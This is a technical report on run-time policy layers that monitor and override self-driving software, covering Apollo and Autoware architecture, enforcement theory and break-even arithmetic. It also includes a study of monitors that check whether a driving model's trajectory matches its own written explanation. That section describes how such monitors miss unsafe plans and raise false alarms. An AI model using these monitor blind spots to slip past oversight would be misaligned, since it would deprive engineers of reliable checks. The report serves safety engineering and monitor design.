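# Run-time policy layers that monitor and change self-driving systems: how they work, how they fail, and how to check and limit them

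## What a run-time policy layer is and where it sits in a self-driving car

A self-driving car uses a chain of software, called the driving stack, to turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. A run-time policy layer is separate software that runs alongside the stack while the car drives. It reads the stack's internal state, which is the values the stack holds or passes between its parts, such as the positions of nearby cars or the path the car is about to follow. It compares those values with written rules, called policies, and in some designs it also changes the values. A policy can be as simple as "do not cross the stop line while the light is red".

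In machine learning, a "policy" is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that maps sensor data to the car's next action. *DiffusionDrive* (2025), for example, describes learning "the driving policy" from raw sensor inputs. This report calls such a controller a "driving model" and uses "policy" only for an explicit rule that software can check. Computer security uses the word the same way. *AVGuardian*, by Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, enforces policies that specify which part of a driving stack may read or write which field of a message.

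### One decision, from camera to brake

Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware are open-source stacks that illustrate how the parts fit together. Both are modular, so separate programs with defined inputs and outputs each do one part of the job. For example, several programs work together when a car approaches a junction where the light is about to turn red.

Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and motion sensors provide the raw data. A localisation module combines several of these to estimate where the car is. Perception software then looks for obstacles and traffic lights. According to the documentation for Apollo 3.0, an old release, searching for traffic lights all the time would take too much computing, so the software uses the car's position and a detailed map to work out when and where to look. Apollo's *Traffic Light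 Perception* lists five possible results: red, yellow, green, black (for a light that is not working) and unknown. Anyone who writes a policy about red lights has to decide what should happen when the result is black or unknown.

Prediction estimates where each obstacle will go next. In Apollo, its output also includes the original obstacle data, so the planner gets its obstacle data from prediction. The planner gets the colour of traffic lights directly from perception.

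Planning combines all this with the route and the car's speed to produce the planned trajectory, a list of future positions and speeds. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers 10 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. When a traffic light is red, the traffic light module in Autoware's planner plans the speed so that the car stops at the stop line marked on the map.

Control turns the trajectory into commands. Autoware's *Control component design* describes general commands that set a target steering angle and how fast to reach it, plus a target speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An adapter then converts these commands into the form the particular vehicle needs, such as pedal positions or brake pressure.

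### Messages, clocks and timestamps

The modules mostly communicate by publish-subscribe messaging. A module publishes messages on a named topic, and every module that subscribes to the topic receives them. Autoware carries its messages with ROS, a common open-source framework for robot software. Apollo also used ROS until version 3.5, when its developers introduced their own framework, Cyber RT. Hong and colleagues found 60 to 80 message types in the two stacks, each with up to dozens of fields. A policy layer can therefore read a great deal of data by subscribing to topics, without changes to any module's code.

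The modules run on different schedules. In Apollo 3.0, the radar delivers data every 10 milliseconds and the lidar every 100. Prediction runs when a new obstacle message arrives, while planning runs on a fixed timer. Autoware's controller computes a new command about every 30 milliseconds, according to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specification.

A fast controller can work with a slower planner because the trajectory reaches well into the future. *Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware* (2019), which connects Apollo's planner to a separate controller, points out that the controller can carry on through a short delay or a lost message. The controller in that design can run so fast because it makes no collision checks of its own. If a policy layer alters a trajectory after the planner has released it, no later step in that design checks the altered version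 for collisions, so the layer has to do this itself.

Messages also carry timestamps, which can record when a sensor took a measurement, when a module sent the message or when it last updated the value. Under Autoware's interface guidelines, developers should make clear which one they mean. For example, a camera may capture a yellow light just before it changes, and the message reporting "yellow" may go out just after. A policy layer that has only the sending time would treat yellow as the current colour.

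### What the layer reads, decides and changes

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, a policy layer for Apollo, give a small worked example that fits the red light well. The car is 44 metres from the stop line and the planner has just released this trajectory, here thinned out to one point every two seconds:

| Time from now (s) | Planned speed (m/s) | Distance to stop line (m) | Predicted light |
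| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.01 | 44.00 | green |
| 2 | 6.13 | 30.66 | yellow |
| 4 | 5.44 | 19.17 | yellow |
| 6 | 5.09 | 8.15 | yellow |
| 8 | 3.89 | −0.75 | red |

The car slows down, but not enough. After eight seconds, the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the line, still moving at nearly 4 metres per second.

To build this table, a layer has to read the planned trajectory, the position of the stop line on the map, and the colour of the light now and over the next few seconds. The future colour may not be available. Autoware's traffic-light messages give the current state of each light, so a layer in Autoware would have to forecast the colour itself or use a more cautious policy that treats yellow as a reason to stop.

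Next the layer checks the plan against the policy "do not cross the stop line while the light is red". At the planned speeds, the car crosses the line at roughly 7.8 seconds, but the table shows only that the light turns red between 6 and 8 seconds. If it turns red at 7.9 seconds, the car crosses on yellow and the plan obeys the policy. Real trajectories have far more points, which locate the car more precisely but don't correct a poor forecast of the light. If a good forecast puts the change at 7 seconds, the plan breaks the policy, and the layer can respond in several ways.

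The layer can simply monitor, recording a violation or raising a warning without changing the trajectory. An error in the layer then affects the car's movement only if a person or other software acts on the warning.

Every other response is an intervention. The layer can block the trajectory from reaching the controller. The controller may then keep following the previous trajectory, which may also cross the line, because the planner probably made it a fraction of a second earlier from much the same data. If the layer instead blocks the final commands, the vehicle should make an emergency stop, because Autoware's specification requires one when commands no longer arrive often enough.

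The layer can also change the trajectory, keeping the path but lowering the speeds so that the car stops at the line. In the example, this takes only gentle braking, at about 0.56 metres per second squared if the car brakes from the start, or about 1.6 if it waits until the six-second point. Alternatively, the layer can replace the whole trajectory with a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have checked in advance, such as braking to a stop in the lane.

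The last two responses are both overrides here, because the stack decided to drive on and the car now stops. Slightly reducing the speed of a trajectory that already ends at the line is an intervention but not an override, because it doesn't change the stack's decision to stop.

Unless the planner receives the correction as input, its next trajectory may cross the line again, and the layer will have to correct that one too.

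### Three places to act

**Messages between modules.** The layer can sit between the planner and the controller, where it receives each trajectory and passes on either the original or a corrected version. Autoware already has a component in this position, the planning validator. In the default set-up described in Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*, the validator reads the trajectory from one topic and publishes it on another, and the controller listens only to the second. *Technical Report* (2022), a threat analysis of Apollo, notes that Cyber RT lets several components publish on the same topic. If a layer published its corrected trajectory on the same topic as the planner, the controller would receive both versions.

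A layer can also act further upstream. It could change "yellow" to "red" in the traffic-light message and let the planner plan the stop. This has the advantage that the planner would take other cars into account as usual, but the planner and any other module that reads the altered message would be working from a false value.

Some values and settings inside a module are open to other software by design. Autoware's planner accepts a speed limit from outside, and a dedicated component selects one limit from those that the external interface and the planning modules supply. Cyber RT has a parameter service that gives modules access to shared settings. Other values, such as a trajectory that the planner considered and rejected, may never leave the module, and a policy layer can reach them only if someone adds code to the module.

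Settings also control a car only indirectly. A lower speed limit would make the car reach the junction later and more slowly, but it would not make the car stop at the line. The limit would also stay in force after the junction until something raised it.

A layer that acts on **final commands** sits between the controller and the vehicle. In Autoware, a command gate at this point chooses between commands from the controller, a human operator and the emergency system, and limits abnormal values such as a sudden change in steering. A layer that bypassed such a gate to send its own brake command would have little effect, because Autoware uses only the latest command and the controller sends another about 30 milliseconds later.

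Apollo 3.0 splits the work at this point between two modules. Monitor checks the other modules and the hardware for failures, and Guardian acts on Monitor's reports. If there is no failure, Guardian passes the commands on unchanged. After a failure, it blocks the commands from reaching the vehicle and stops the car. It brakes gently if the ultrasonic sensors are working and detect no obstacle, and hard if the sensors do not respond.

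When a layer acts on commands, little can go wrong afterwards, but commands contain little information. A target steering angle and a target acceleration don't describe the stop line or the traffic light, so the layer has to get that information from elsewhere before it can apply the red-light policy.

Guardian and the command gate can only loosely be called policy layers. Guardian responds to failed software and hardware, and the gate responds to commands that are abnormal in themselves. The trajectory in the table could come from a stack with working modules and smooth commands, in which case both would let it through. The planning validator is closer to a full policy layer. Autoware's developers keep it independent of the planning modules because users can freely add and swap those modules, which makes it hard to hold them all to the same level of safety. A separate check maintains a minimum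 level of safety whichever planner is used. When a trajectory fails the check, the validator can change it, stop sending it or report the problem, which covers most of the range from monitoring to intervention.

### End-to-end driving models

All of this requires the stack to have separate parts that pass readable values between them. An end-to-end driving model may have no such values. Autoware's documentation describes the purest form of such a model as "a single monolithic neural network" that turns sensor data into a trajectory. One Autoware package runs a network that maps images from six cameras to trajectories. It produces no intermediate message showing that the light is yellow. The network may well represent the colour in its internal numbers, but those numbers have no labels, so a written rule cannot refer to them as it can to a field called "traffic light state".

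A policy layer can still check and change the trajectory and commands of such a model, but it has less information to work with. To apply the red-light policy, it would need a second source for the colour of the light and the position of the stop line, such as a conventional perception module running alongside the network and a map. The layer would then be comparing one system's output with another's observations, and when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

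Many designs fall in between. Some use learned modules for perception and planning but keep the two separate, so at least some readable values remain. Autoware's newer architecture is meant to support the whole range. Any number of "generators", from the rule-based planner to a single network, propose trajectories, and a "selector" checks them against requirements such as traffic rules and the drivable area before picking one. Version 2.0.0 runs only one generator at a time, with the rule-based planner as the default and a learned planner as the alternative, and does not yet start the selector. Either planner's trajectory still goes through the planning validator before it reaches the controller.

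## Deciding whether to add the layer and how much it may do

A policy layer can prevent crashes that the driving stack would have caused, but it can also cause new ones. Whether to add the layer depends on how often each happens and how severe the crashes are. Frequency and severity both depend on the layer's authority, meaning which values it may change, by how much, for how long and in which situations.

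### Why add a second check

A policy layer runs during the drive, so it checks the situations that actually occur, including those that no tester thought of. The driverless taxi company Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel, yet its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. Learned components make the gaps in testing harder to judge. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) warns that a model's accuracy on test data can inspire too much confidence, because relying on that figure means assuming that future data will resemble past data.

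A policy layer helps in a situation the tests missed only if its policy applies to that situation. A list of known hazards would have much the same gaps as the tests. A policy about outcomes, such as "do not plan a path through an occupied space", covers a mattress on the motorway as well as a stopped car. Checking a plan against such a policy is also easier than producing the plan, so the checker can be much smaller than the planner.

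Small software is easier to verify, meaning to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to the large networks in modern self-driving systems. Its design adds a safety layer that uses a conventional algorithm to detect obstacles in lidar data. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. From this, engineers can calculate a speed below which the car can always stop in time. The proof covers only whether an obstacle exists, so it would not help with a red light.

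Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show why simplicity matters. Suppose a complex system and an equally complex backup each fail once in 1,000 demands. We can't multiply these rates to get a double failure once in a million demands, because some situations are hard for any software and tend to defeat both systems. Suppose instead that the backup is so simple that there is at most a 1 in 100 chance it contains any relevant fault. The chance that both systems fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on how hard the situation is. Littlewood and Rushby then add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both systems, so shared causes account for half of the estimated failures in their example.

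Another reason to add the layer is that rules are quicker to change than driving models. Sun and colleagues keep their policies outside Apollo's modules, in a language built for traffic laws. One line of that language can express a Chinese regulation that requires fog lights and hazard lights in fog. A company entering a new country could add such a line and test it, whereas a driving model might need new data, retraining and retesting of everything else it does. The advantage is smaller for rules that affect the car's path, because the planner still ignores them and the layer has to correct it repeatedly.

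Waymo accepts the general case for adding a layer. It calls its own validation layer, which checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, "non-negotiable". But that layer is itself based on AI, so the argument that relies on the checker being small and provable does not apply to it. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no reload button. This risk is a good reason to check a learned planner, but it applies equally to a learned checker.

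### What can go wrong with it

The layer is more software to build, test and update along with the stack, and it can wrongly reject a correct decision by the stack. Littlewood and Rushby stress that adding a monitor creates the risk of a false alarm. Their main example is American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data connection, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover.

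The monitor had no authority over the flight controls, and one incident can't show how common such incidents are. But the monitor worked as its designers had specified, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have helped. A car could have the same problem if a policy treated very strong deceleration as a sensor fault, because the policy would trigger during a real emergency stop.

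Making a monitor less likely to raise false alarms can also make it miss real problems. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight to London because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer could detect the low level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that computer's warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably set it up this way to avoid false alarms.

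Faults that the layer shares with the stack are harder to see. Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data reaching the stack is accurate, and their layer checks the planned trajectory against the stack's own predictions. Such a layer can catch planning errors but not perception errors. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner plans a path through her and the layer approves it.

A validation layer can run as separate software and still rely on the same information as the planner it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a validation layer that is separate from the model that generates trajectories, but the same underlying model, the Waymo Foundation Model, produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them. An error early in that model could therefore affect both. The post gives no figures for how often the layer misses a bad plan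 or rejects a good one.

The obvious remedy is to give the layer its own perception, but this adds cost and a second set of perception errors. Safety standards normally keep unverified machine-learning outputs out of a safety layer, because faults can spread through the data. As a compromise, Bansal and colleagues let their layer use the stack's lane detection, arguing that lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's outputs. A fault in the stack's obstacle detector then can't reach the safety layer through the lane data. However, if both functions use the same camera, dirt on it can still impair both.

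### Degrees of authority

Besides deciding whether to add a layer, designers can choose how much authority to give it. The table ranks seven degrees of authority, roughly by how far the layer's decisions replace the driving stack's.

| Authority | What it can prevent | New harm it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Nothing on this drive; engineers can use the records to fix the stack | Slow the stack down if both share a computer |
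| Warn | A crash that a person or other software still has time to avoid | Prompt a needless reaction, or teach people to ignore warnings |
| Veto | The car following a plan that breaks a policy | Leave the car with an old plan, or none |
| Change settings | A whole class of risky plans, such as fast driving in heavy rain | Make the car too slow for the traffic, or leave a limit on after the reason has gone |
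| Edit the plan | One particular violation, often with a small change | Send the car along a trajectory that the planner never checked |
| Rewrite internal state | Bad plans that come from a wrong value | Spread a false value to every module that reads it |
| Take over | A crash even when the planner has failed completely | Turn any error in the layer directly into braking or steering |

The order is only rough, because the limits on each power matter as much as the type of power. A layer that may take over only to brake gently for one second can do less harm than one that may add obstacles to the stack's internal state. The brake command has one direct effect on the car, which engineers can test at different speeds. An invented obstacle might make the planner brake, swerve or change lanes, depending on what else is nearby.

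Giving the layer more authority also makes it harder to argue that the layer is simple. A layer that logs red-light violations only has to detect them, but one that edits the plan also has to find a safe alternative, which means tracking the car behind and the pedestrian at the kerb. A layer that can take over in any situation is close to a second driving stack, and nobody can verify a driving stack the way they would verify a small checker.

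Some designs override the driving stack only after trying a milder step. The safety layer of Bansal and colleagues extends Simplex, an older design in which a simple controller takes over from a complex one near danger. When a plan breaks a constraint, the layer first requests a new plan that meets it, and overrides the stack only if the new plan also fails. This can avoid some needless stops if there is time to replan.

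### Why halting suits programs but not cars

The theory of run-time enforcement began with monitors that could only stop a program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that see each step a program is about to take and terminate the program if the step would break the policy. One of its example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a file, and it stops the program if the program then tries to send a message.

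Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing occurs at a definite point and cannot be undone afterwards. An example is "Do not cross the stop line while the light is red." "Reach the destination eventually" is not a safety property, because a car that has not yet arrived may still do so, and there is never a moment at which it has definitely broken the policy.

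Halting a program before a step that would break the policy prevents the violation, though the user loses a service. A car, however, keeps moving when its software stops. At 5 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the layer first reacts 2 metres before a line the car must not cross, the car will cross it. Even a car that stops in time may still be in danger, for example on a level crossing or in front of a lorry.

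Schneider recognised that a monitor can stop a program but not the passage of time, so it cannot enforce a deadline in seconds by halting. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" by halting, because the violation happens when the clock ticks.

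Like the clock, many important events in traffic are ones the layer can observe but can't prevent, such as a light changing or a pedestrian stepping out. A useful policy therefore has to apply earlier, while the car can still obey it. For the red light, it could require v² ≤ 2as, where v is the car's speed, s is its distance from the line and a is the strongest braking the designers want to rely on. In the earlier example, the car is 8.15 metres from the line after six seconds and moving at 5.09 metres per second. If a is 1.5 metres per second squared, v² is 25.9 and 2as is only 24.5. The plan breaks the policy at that point, about two seconds before the car would cross the line, and slightly firmer braking can still stop it in time.

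*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than halt a system. Suppression automata can drop individual actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both. In their account, a good monitor is sound, meaning that everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the policy.

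An edit automaton can enforce any property of a program's finite runs by holding actions back until the whole sequence is legal. For example, if a customer may take apples only if she also pays for them, the monitor holds back "take" until "pay" arrives and then releases both. A car can't wait like this, because a steering command that arrives two seconds late has a different effect. Ligatti and colleagues also proved that if monitors must pass on every acceptable action at once and can assume nothing about the program in advance, all their monitors, including those that can only halt, enforce exactly the safety properties. For a car, the main benefit of editing is therefore that the controller receives a corrected action instead of nothing when the stack breaks a policy.

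Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, study something closer to a driving stack, software that reads inputs and produces outputs in an endless cycle. Their enforcer cannot halt the software or delay its outputs, so it must release an output in every cycle, and it may change a value only when the original would break the policy. When several changes would satisfy the policy, it may pick one at random. Random choice is fine for the theory, but a policy layer in a car needs some further basis for choosing, because gentle braking, hard braking and a swerve might all satisfy a red-light policy.

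The 2016 theory also covers only true-or-false values, while a car also has quantities such as speed and distance. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) extends enforcement to hybrid systems, which combine separate events with continuously changing quantities. But its enforcers may delay events, and a car must sometimes act without delay.

All these guarantees are relative to the policy as written. Schneider notes that a stricter policy than necessary still prevents the bad thing but may also forbid harmless behaviour, and in the extreme case forbids everything. If the policy forbids the car from ever moving, a layer that keeps it parked is both sound and transparent with respect to that policy. The theory includes no standard for how much needless intervention is acceptable.

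### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation gives a first answer. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from measured driving. Let:

- h be the number of crashes per million kilometres without the layer
- d be the share of those crashes that the layer prevents
- f be the number of false interventions per million kilometres, meaning interventions when the stack's own decision was safe
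- c be the chance that a false intervention causes a crash

The layer prevents h × d crashes per million kilometres and causes f × c. It reduces crashes if

h × d > f × c.

If h = 1, d = 0.8 and c = 1/2,000, the layer prevents 0.8 crashes per million kilometres. f must then stay below 0.8 × 2,000 = 1,600 false interventions per million kilometres, or one per 625 kilometres.

Counting crashes treats a dented bumper like a death. Ellis and colleagues observe that stopping needlessly is likely to cost less than hitting a pedestrian. To allow for this, multiply the left side by the average severity of the crashes prevented and the right side by the average severity of those caused. The limit on f then changes a great deal, as it does when the other values change:

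| Change from the first example | Highest f per million km | Kilometres per false intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,600 | 625 |
| Prevented crashes are 10 times as severe as caused ones | 16,000 | 62.5 |
| Caused crashes are 4 times as severe as prevented ones | 400 | 2,500 |
| Shared perception faults cut d to 0.4 | 800 | 1,250 |
| The stack improves, so h falls to 0.1 | 160 | 6,250 |
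| False interventions happen in dense, fast traffic, so c rises to 1/200 | 160 | 6,250 |

The severity weights could count for or against adding the layer. In a city, a layer may prevent collisions with pedestrians but cause some low-speed rear-end collisions. On a motorway, a policy meant to prevent minor scrapes could cause a high-speed crash by braking for no reason. It therefore makes sense to do the calculation separately for each policy and type of road, and to grant authority only where the result is clearly positive.

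The fifth row implies that as the stack improves, the layer has fewer crashes left to prevent, so it must become more accurate to remain worth having. A false-intervention rate that was acceptable at launch could cause net harm a few years later, even if the layer hasn't changed.

Littlewood and Rushby's formula for a monitored system is similar, with separate costs for missed failures and false alarms, but it adds a term to each for faults in shared mechanisms such as sensors. They estimate that a monitor would usefully reduce risk even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a fault that makes it miss failures. For faults that cause false alarms, they suggest a chance as low as 1 in a million if a false alarm has serious consequences. That could rise to about 1 in 1,000 if testing showed that false alarms would be rare even with such a fault. These figures are for very simple monitors, so a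 layer that edits trajectories would need much more evidence to claim them.

Engineers can estimate f with a layer that only logs, because the stack's own decision goes ahead and they can see whether it was safe. At 1,600 per million kilometres, they should see about 16 false interventions in 10,000 kilometres. Estimating h takes far longer because crashes are so rare. They can learn little about c from the logs, because the layer never makes the car brake.

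The inequality also leaves out harm short of a crash, such as a passenger's bruises or a blocked junction. If this harm amounts to 1/10,000 of a crash per false intervention, the limit in the first example falls from 1,600 to about 1,330.

The most sensitive setting that breaks even is rarely the best one. Suppose that, per million kilometres, a layer with the first example's values makes 200 false interventions, prevents 0.8 crashes and causes 0.1, for a net reduction of 0.7 crashes. If its designers made it react sooner, it might prevent 0.85 crashes but make 500 false interventions, which would cause 0.25. The more sensitive layer would still pass the break-even test easily, but its net reduction would be only 0.6 crashes.

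## Choosing which internal values to read and change

Once designers have decided how much authority the layer needs, they have to choose which values it can read and change, and the policy is the best place to start. For the red-light policy, the layer reads the planned trajectory, the stop line, the colour of the light and their timestamps. If it is allowed to correct the plan, it also writes new speeds. It doesn't need to read the car's identification number or write steering angles.

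A policy layer can access a value inside a driving stack in several ways. The choice affects what the layer can monitor, how much computing power it needs and how it fails when developers update the stack.

| Method of access | What the layer can see | Main cost | What an update can break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept messages | Values that modules send to each other | Delay, if messages have to wait for the layer | Field names, units, or the link to the messaging software |
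| Add code to the modules | Almost anything a module computes, including plans it rejects | Engineers have to understand, change and retest the stack's own code | Any added line, when someone rewrites the code around it |
| Change planner settings | Only the settings themselves | The layer can act only where developers provided a setting | A setting's name, default value or effect |
| Read a driving model's stated reasoning | What the model writes about its next manoeuvre | Interpreting free text fast enough | The wording, and how well the text matches the driving |
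| Read or change a driving model's activations | Whatever a decoder can extract from the network's internal numbers | Labelled data and a decoder for each network | The decoder, whenever developers retrain the network |

### Intercepting messages

A layer can subscribe to a topic, which adds no delay between the modules but doesn't let the layer stop or change a message. It can instead sit between the sender and the receiver, where it can do both, but every message has to wait for it. The permission system of Hong and colleagues, described below, offers both options. One mode only detects violations and runs apart from the car's decision-making, and the other also enforces the rules and adds a few milliseconds of delay.

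Neither option changes the modules' own code, so developers can rewrite a module without breaking the layer as long as its messages stay the same. However, messages sometimes change between versions. The field that contains the car's identification number is called "license" in Apollo 3.5 and "vehicle_id" in version 5.0, so a policy that uses the old name would not find the field in the newer version. If the layer ignores missing fields, the policy stops working and nobody notices, so it is safer for the layer not to start. This check won't catch a field that keeps its name but changes from kilometres per hour to metres per second.

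An update can also replace the messaging software itself. Hong and colleagues built their enforcement into ROS, so a team using a version of Apollo that runs on Cyber RT would have to rebuild it. Sun and colleagues wrote their layer for Apollo 6.0 and 7.0. The layer also relies on a component from another project, LawBreaker, which its maintainers must keep compatible too.

### Adding code to the modules

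Engineers have to instrument a module's source code to see values that never leave the module, such as rejected trajectories. This means adding lines that copy the values out while the module runs.

*AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022) adds code to a whole self-driving stack, Apollo 6.0. The code collects the required information from all parts of the stack and sends it to a central module, which examines it. Users write their own defences, which run on this combined information and can cover many kinds of threat.

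A central view helps because some errors show up only when two parts of the stack disagree. If the estimated position jumps three metres sideways, the new position may look normal until it is compared with a steering angle and wheel speeds that show the car driving straight ahead.

Zhang and colleagues found that the framework was easy to add to Apollo and caused an almost negligible delay. The combined information also made existing intrusion detection methods more accurate. Since intrusion detection is a form of monitoring, this result supports letting a layer read many internal values. Whether the layer can safely change as many is a separate question, because a wrong change can affect how the car drives, not just cause a false alarm.

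*Multi-IF* (2020), by contrast, rules out instrumentation for its anomaly detector, which is designed for stacks built on ROS. It describes the architecture and program logic of self-driving software as too complex to monitor and analyse directly. The detector's developers were building a wider framework that isolates the stack's components from each other and gives each one a subsystem that inspects it as it runs.

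*AVMaestro* shows that skilled researchers can instrument one version of one stack, which is compatible with the objection in *Multi-IF* about how much of the code someone has to understand. Someone has to repeat that work for every release. If developers delete a variable that an added line reads, the software won't compile, so the engineers find out at once. But if developers keep the variable and calculate it later in the cycle, the added line still compiles and copies out the previous cycle's value.

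Instrumentation also puts part of the policy layer inside the module it is supposed to check. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes over a module can bypass any check in its code. The decision to intervene therefore belongs in a separate program, as in a design with a central module. Even then, a compromised module could send that program false values.

### Changing planner settings

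A layer can also influence the planner by changing settings that the planner's developers provide, such as a maximum speed or a minimum following distance. The μDrive language, covered in the next section, takes this approach. The layer has to learn from other sources that it is raining or that a school is nearby. After it changes a setting, the planner produces a new trajectory with its usual collision checks. A trajectory edited after the planner released it would not go through these checks.

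The method takes little compute, but it can change only the settings that the planner's developers made adjustable. It can also fail without an error message. Suppose a team replaces its rule-based planner with a learned one. The setting for following distance may still exist, and the layer may still change it, but the new planner may never read it. To catch this, the team has to change the setting in simulation after each update and confirm that the car keeps a different distance, because the setting can accept a new value without affecting how the car drives.

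### Comparing a driving model's plan with its stated reasoning

End-to-end driving models have few readable values, but some newer ones write a short explanation before they output a trajectory. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied whether a monitor can use this text in Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA. At each planning step, the model writes an explanation such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead" and then plans the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor treats the explanation as a temporary policy and checks whether the trajectory follows it.

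The check is only useful if the explanation is right. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Human annotators judged whether each explanation fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense, and only 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 got the scene wrong, for example by describing a car in the next lane as the car ahead. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases about staying in lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

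Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory that came with them. To find these mismatches automatically, the researchers built three monitors. The rule-based monitor translates the text and the trajectory into a fixed set of labels and compares them. The "ego-frame" monitor gives the text and the planned positions to another AI model, the judge, which scores how well they match. The "lane-aware" monitor also gives the judge each planned position's distance from the centre of the lane, using a detailed map.

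The map matters most on bends. In one case, the road curved right, and the model's explanation was that the car would move left to avoid a rubbish bin. Within the lane, the car did move left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the ego-frame monitor wrongly reported a mismatch.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches found, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. With raw positions, the four judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62. Lane information raised every one of them:

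| Monitor and judge | F1 for mismatches | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Typical time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | no figure |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

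Alpamayo produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds, so a judge that takes 3.75 seconds can check about one plan in 38. Jev 1.14 is almost fast enough to check every plan because it returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, but it is the least accurate of the judges.

Unsafe trajectories seem to contradict their explanations more often than safe ones. Seven of the nine unsafe trajectories did, compared with 19 of the 91 safe ones. Because nine is a small sample, the researchers also picked 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, and ten of those contradicted their explanations.

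The false alarms are a much bigger obstacle to intervention. Even the most accurate judge flagged 18 of 91 safe plans, or about 20%. At ten plans a second, that would be two false alarms a second. A layer that braked at every alarm would be unusable at anything close to that rate, though the rate in ordinary driving could be very different because Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%.

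A stricter threshold has a similar effect. If the lane-aware monitor raises an alarm only when the judge gives the lowest possible score, at least 77% of its alarms are correct with every judge, but it finds at most 42% of mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold when an alarm triggers something disruptive, such as a fallback, and a loose one when it only logs the plan for review.

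This kind of monitor compares a model's plan with the model's own explanation, so it cannot catch a dangerous plan that matches its explanation, however good the judge is. If the model wrongly detects a clear lane and then moves into it, the plan and explanation agree, which is the problem of shared faults again. Two of the nine unsafe trajectories did exactly what the explanation described. Another eight unsafe trajectories came with unreliable explanations, and the researchers excluded those pairs before testing the monitors. A car would have no human annotator to exclude them.

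The researchers also ran the monitors on recorded plans without letting alarms affect the driving, so the study can't show whether acting on alarms would make a car safer. For now, the evidence supports using such a monitor to pick out plans for engineers to review. The figures apply to one version of one model. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026, and a team that switched to it would have to measure again how often its explanations are right. The rule-based monitor would need the most changes, because it recognises manoeuvres from a dictionary of 200 phrases that the researchers compiled for Alpamayo's wording.

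### Reading and altering a driving model's predictions

A model's explanation is an output and may not reflect how the model arrived at the trajectory. The network computes the trajectory from its activations, the numbers that each stage passes to the next. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to read other vehicles' future positions from these activations and then to change the activations.

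The study covered three models. One learned to copy recorded human driving, another learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third, SMART, predicts the movements of many vehicles at once. All three receive vehicle positions and a map as input, not camera images.

The researchers read predictions using a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on the activations. They divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid, and the probe predicted which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Each square is 12.5 metres wide, or about three motorway lanes, so a policy about keeping out of an occupied lane would need a much finer grid.

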